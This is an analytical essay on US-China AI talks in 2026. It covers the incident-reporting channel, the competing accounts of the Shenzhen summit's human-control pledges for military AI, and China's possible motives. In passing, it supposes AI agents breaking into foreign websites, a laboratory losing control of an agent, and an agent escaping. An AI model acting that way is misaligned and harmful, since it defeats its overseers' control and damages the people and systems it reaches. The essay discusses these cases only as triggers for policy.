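Officials discussed AI again in September, just before the Washington summit. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that they did so during economic and trade consultations. Bessent led the American side. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, calls this the countries' first AI dialogue, but it was the first only of Trump's second term, since the Geneva meeting came earlier. Because the same officials discuss AI accidents and trade, either government could easily try to exchange a concession on one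 for a concession on the other.

The September summit produced the most definite commitments so far. The White House announced in a fact sheet a regular dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of AI, with another meeting due by November, and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Both governments announced the channel and agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, CBS News reported. Beijing called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

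The channel still needed rules for when to use it. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to require its large AI companies to report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree on a threshold and probably assign technical staff. An AI agent that broke into websites in the other country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan expected the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution thought a case affecting nuclear command systems should reach both presidents quickly.

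These thresholds matter to China because they affect how much it learns about American accidents. The best-known accidents of 2026 involved American systems, and a laboratory that had lost control of an agent would have good reasons to keep quiet about it. Beijing will learn about very few American accidents if the threshold is a hospital losing power, but it may learn about many if the threshold is unauthorised access to a Chinese website. Triolo expects that whether the channel survives a crisis will depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information.

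Bessent described wider aims in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations shortly before the Shenzhen meeting. According to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), he expected the two sides to try to prevent misunderstandings and to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". He said they were establishing the incident channel. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reported that he wanted to advance the dialogue in Shenzhen but warned against illusions about the two countries' differences.

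### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, three days after Washington restricted Chinese access to rented AI chips. The two sides have described the AI part of the conversation differently.

In the Chinese account, Xi said the countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that China's foreign ministry also recorded Trump calling for cooperation, but described no safety mechanism that the two had agreed on. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report that compared the two versions, says the ministry named no limits on military systems.

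The American account is more specific, but it comes from interviews and press conferences. Trump did not spell out what the "joint guardrails" were. Bessent described the military agreement in three ways in the same CNBC interview:

- Humans should always take part in any military decision that AI makes.
- AI should not be autonomous for major military actions.
- Nobody should launch a major military operation without a human being involved.

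If a general approved an attack by 500 drones and software then chose each target, the general's approval would satisfy the third version. The attack would break the first version if choosing a target counts as a military decision. Whether it broke the second would depend on whether each strike is a "major" action. Centrum.cz raises the same problem, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or who would monitor it.

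The presidents probably did discuss the subject, since Bessent's claim fits the 2024 nuclear statement and Xi's public demand for human control. But Xi was speaking about AI in general and did not commit China's military to anything specific. The American and Chinese militaries are also moving towards faster, more automated warfare. US Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command in September, and Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's military wants to use AI to act faster than its adversaries.

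| Date | What the governments agreed or described | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Both governments' written accounts |
| May 2026 | A new dialogue on AI | Official announcements, with nothing signed |
| September 2026 | The dialogue and a channel for incidents | A White House fact sheet and a Chinese statement |
| Early November 2026 | Exchanges on how to test models before release | Bessent's speech, as an expectation |
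| 19 November 2026 | Coordination on safety and human control of AI | The Chinese account, as an appeal by Xi |
| 20 November 2026 | "Joint guardrails" | Trump's remarks |
| 20 November 2026 | Human involvement in military decisions | Bessent's interview |

Written commitments are not necessarily binding, and none of those in the table provides for inspections or penalties. But if one side broke a written commitment, the other could cite the text. By contrast, if China's army gave a weapon more autonomy in 2027, Beijing could deny that it had ever accepted Bessent's version.

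It is unclear whether the next round of the dialogue took place by November, as the White House had promised. Analysts expected it during or around the Shenzhen summit, and the presidents talked about AI there, but published accounts describe no separate session. Officials might have met without announcing it, or they might have postponed the round, perhaps because of the new chip rule, although neither government has said so. On the day the presidents met, Wu Xinbo of Fudan University told Global Times that the working teams should now strengthen communication and act on the presidents' earlier understandings.

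The presidents' next chance to clarify matters is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump has said that Xi will attend, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). But they will have to divide their attention between AI and trade. The tariff truce expires on 10 January 2027, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). A Reuters report carried by AsiaOne noted that the two sides still had to settle the truce's future and complete their planned tariff cuts.

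### Whether China wants limits

This record does not fully support the claim that China wants limits while it trails. China has asked for talks, common standards and human control, and it has accepted a channel for warnings. It has not publicly offered to stop any training run or to admit inspectors to a laboratory. Washington has not publicly offered a mutual cap either, so nobody knows how Beijing would respond to one.

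Concern about safety would explain much of what China has done. Xi raised human control in September and November, and Chinese experts have discussed AI risks with Americans for years, including in 14 rounds of unofficial talks between Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution since 2019. Xiao Qian, who helps run the Tsinghua centre involved, worries that one country could mistake another's technical failure for an attack. Before the May summit, Xiao recommended expert talks on the most advanced AI, a channel for major incidents, discussions of safety testing and measures to build confidence in military AI. Bessent's list of aims in November was very similar. China may therefore be getting much of what its safety experts have asked for, and their list did not include a cap.

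However, it is easy for a government to talk about safety, and one that wants something else in return has a reason to exaggerate its fear. Looser export controls are the most obvious thing Beijing might want. It objected to export controls in its 2023 initiative, and according to PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* (2026), a Chinese research institute contrasted WAICO's open approach with an American one built on export controls. After the chip rule of 16 November, He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization said that the United States had to take concrete steps to address the friction it had caused.

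But getting American chips soon is presumably not Beijing's main aim, since in November Bessent still reported a "paucity of orders" for Nvidia's H200, which was already on offer. Xi also kept calling for coordination on safety after the November rule, although China had earlier responded to arms sales to Taiwan by suspending nuclear talks with the Biden administration. This suggests that Beijing values the AI talks for more than chips, or that it thinks suspending them would gain it nothing. It might still want the controls lifted, since a licence for second-best chips doesn't guarantee future supply.

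Another explanation is status. Formal talks with Washington present China as one of two leading AI powers, however its models score. Xiao wrote in August 2026 that people increasingly saw China as no longer merely catching up, and described its shift from taking part in AI to shaping international discussions about it. A government that cares about status will dislike any agreement that formally ranks it second, including one that gave it a lower compute limit but left it safer. Chinese scholars are careful, though, not to claim too exclusive a position. Sun insists that cooperation with the United States is not meant to create a "G2", a world run by two powers.

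Sun's caution reflects China's wish for influence among developing countries. Xi presented WAICO as an answer to the call of the Global South, and China pledged 5,000 AI training places for developing countries. These countries could buy Chinese technology and vote with China in international bodies. They also want good models they can run and adapt themselves, and Chinese companies give such models away.

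Two of the researchers' proposals, the MIRI draft and Plan A, would be awkward for Beijing because they would restrict new open-weight models, while WAICO's purpose is partly to support open-source AI. If China accepted these restrictions in a private deal with Washington, it would be helping to restrict technology it had promised to share. It could reduce the damage by bringing WAICO's members into the agreement or securing them access to other models.

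These motives can coexist, and different parts of the Chinese government probably weigh them differently. The record fits concern for safety and a desire for influence among developing countries somewhat better than a simple attempt to obtain chips, because Beijing has spent a year building WAICO and has kept talking to Washington without any relief from the controls. Each motive would make a different offer attractive. A government worried about accidents would value test results, while one concerned with status would want an equal vote. If Washington misjudges China's priorities, it could offer chips in exchange for restraint when China does not particularly want them.

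Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the limited results of September may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. Other Western analysts see them as a basis for further agreements. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology thought a basic conversation about risks was the realistic aim for November. Sisson expected no breakthrough then but thought that even a modest agreement could support later ones. The agreements so far cannot show which view is right, because none has required either country to give up much.

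### The stake China already has

| Kind of stake | From the United States | In WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Decision rights | A say in how the channel works, but none over American AI development | One vote, without a veto |
| Technology access | No guarantee, only licences for H200 chips | Possible benefits from shared standards and open-source work |
| Income | None | None announced |
| Inspection rights | None, but a promise of warnings about serious incidents | None announced |

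China's position is strongest in WAICO, which has no authority over the American laboratories that most worry China. China can help set WAICO's standards, and companies that sell to its members may have to follow them. But the United States can ignore WAICO's decisions unless they affect American exports.

The United States has given China a place in talks and a promise of warnings. The H200 licences are not a stake, because no agreement guarantees them and Washington can change its rules, as it did for rented chips in November. China has also given up very little in these talks, so its small stake does not show that Washington bargained hard.

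The channel comes closest to giving China what a country exposed to American AI accidents would want. But the United States would decide what to report, and a warning might come only after an AI agent had escaped. Exchanges about testing could help earlier, but Bessent spoke of sharing methods, and Chinese officials would also need to see a particular American model's test results to judge whether it was safe to release.
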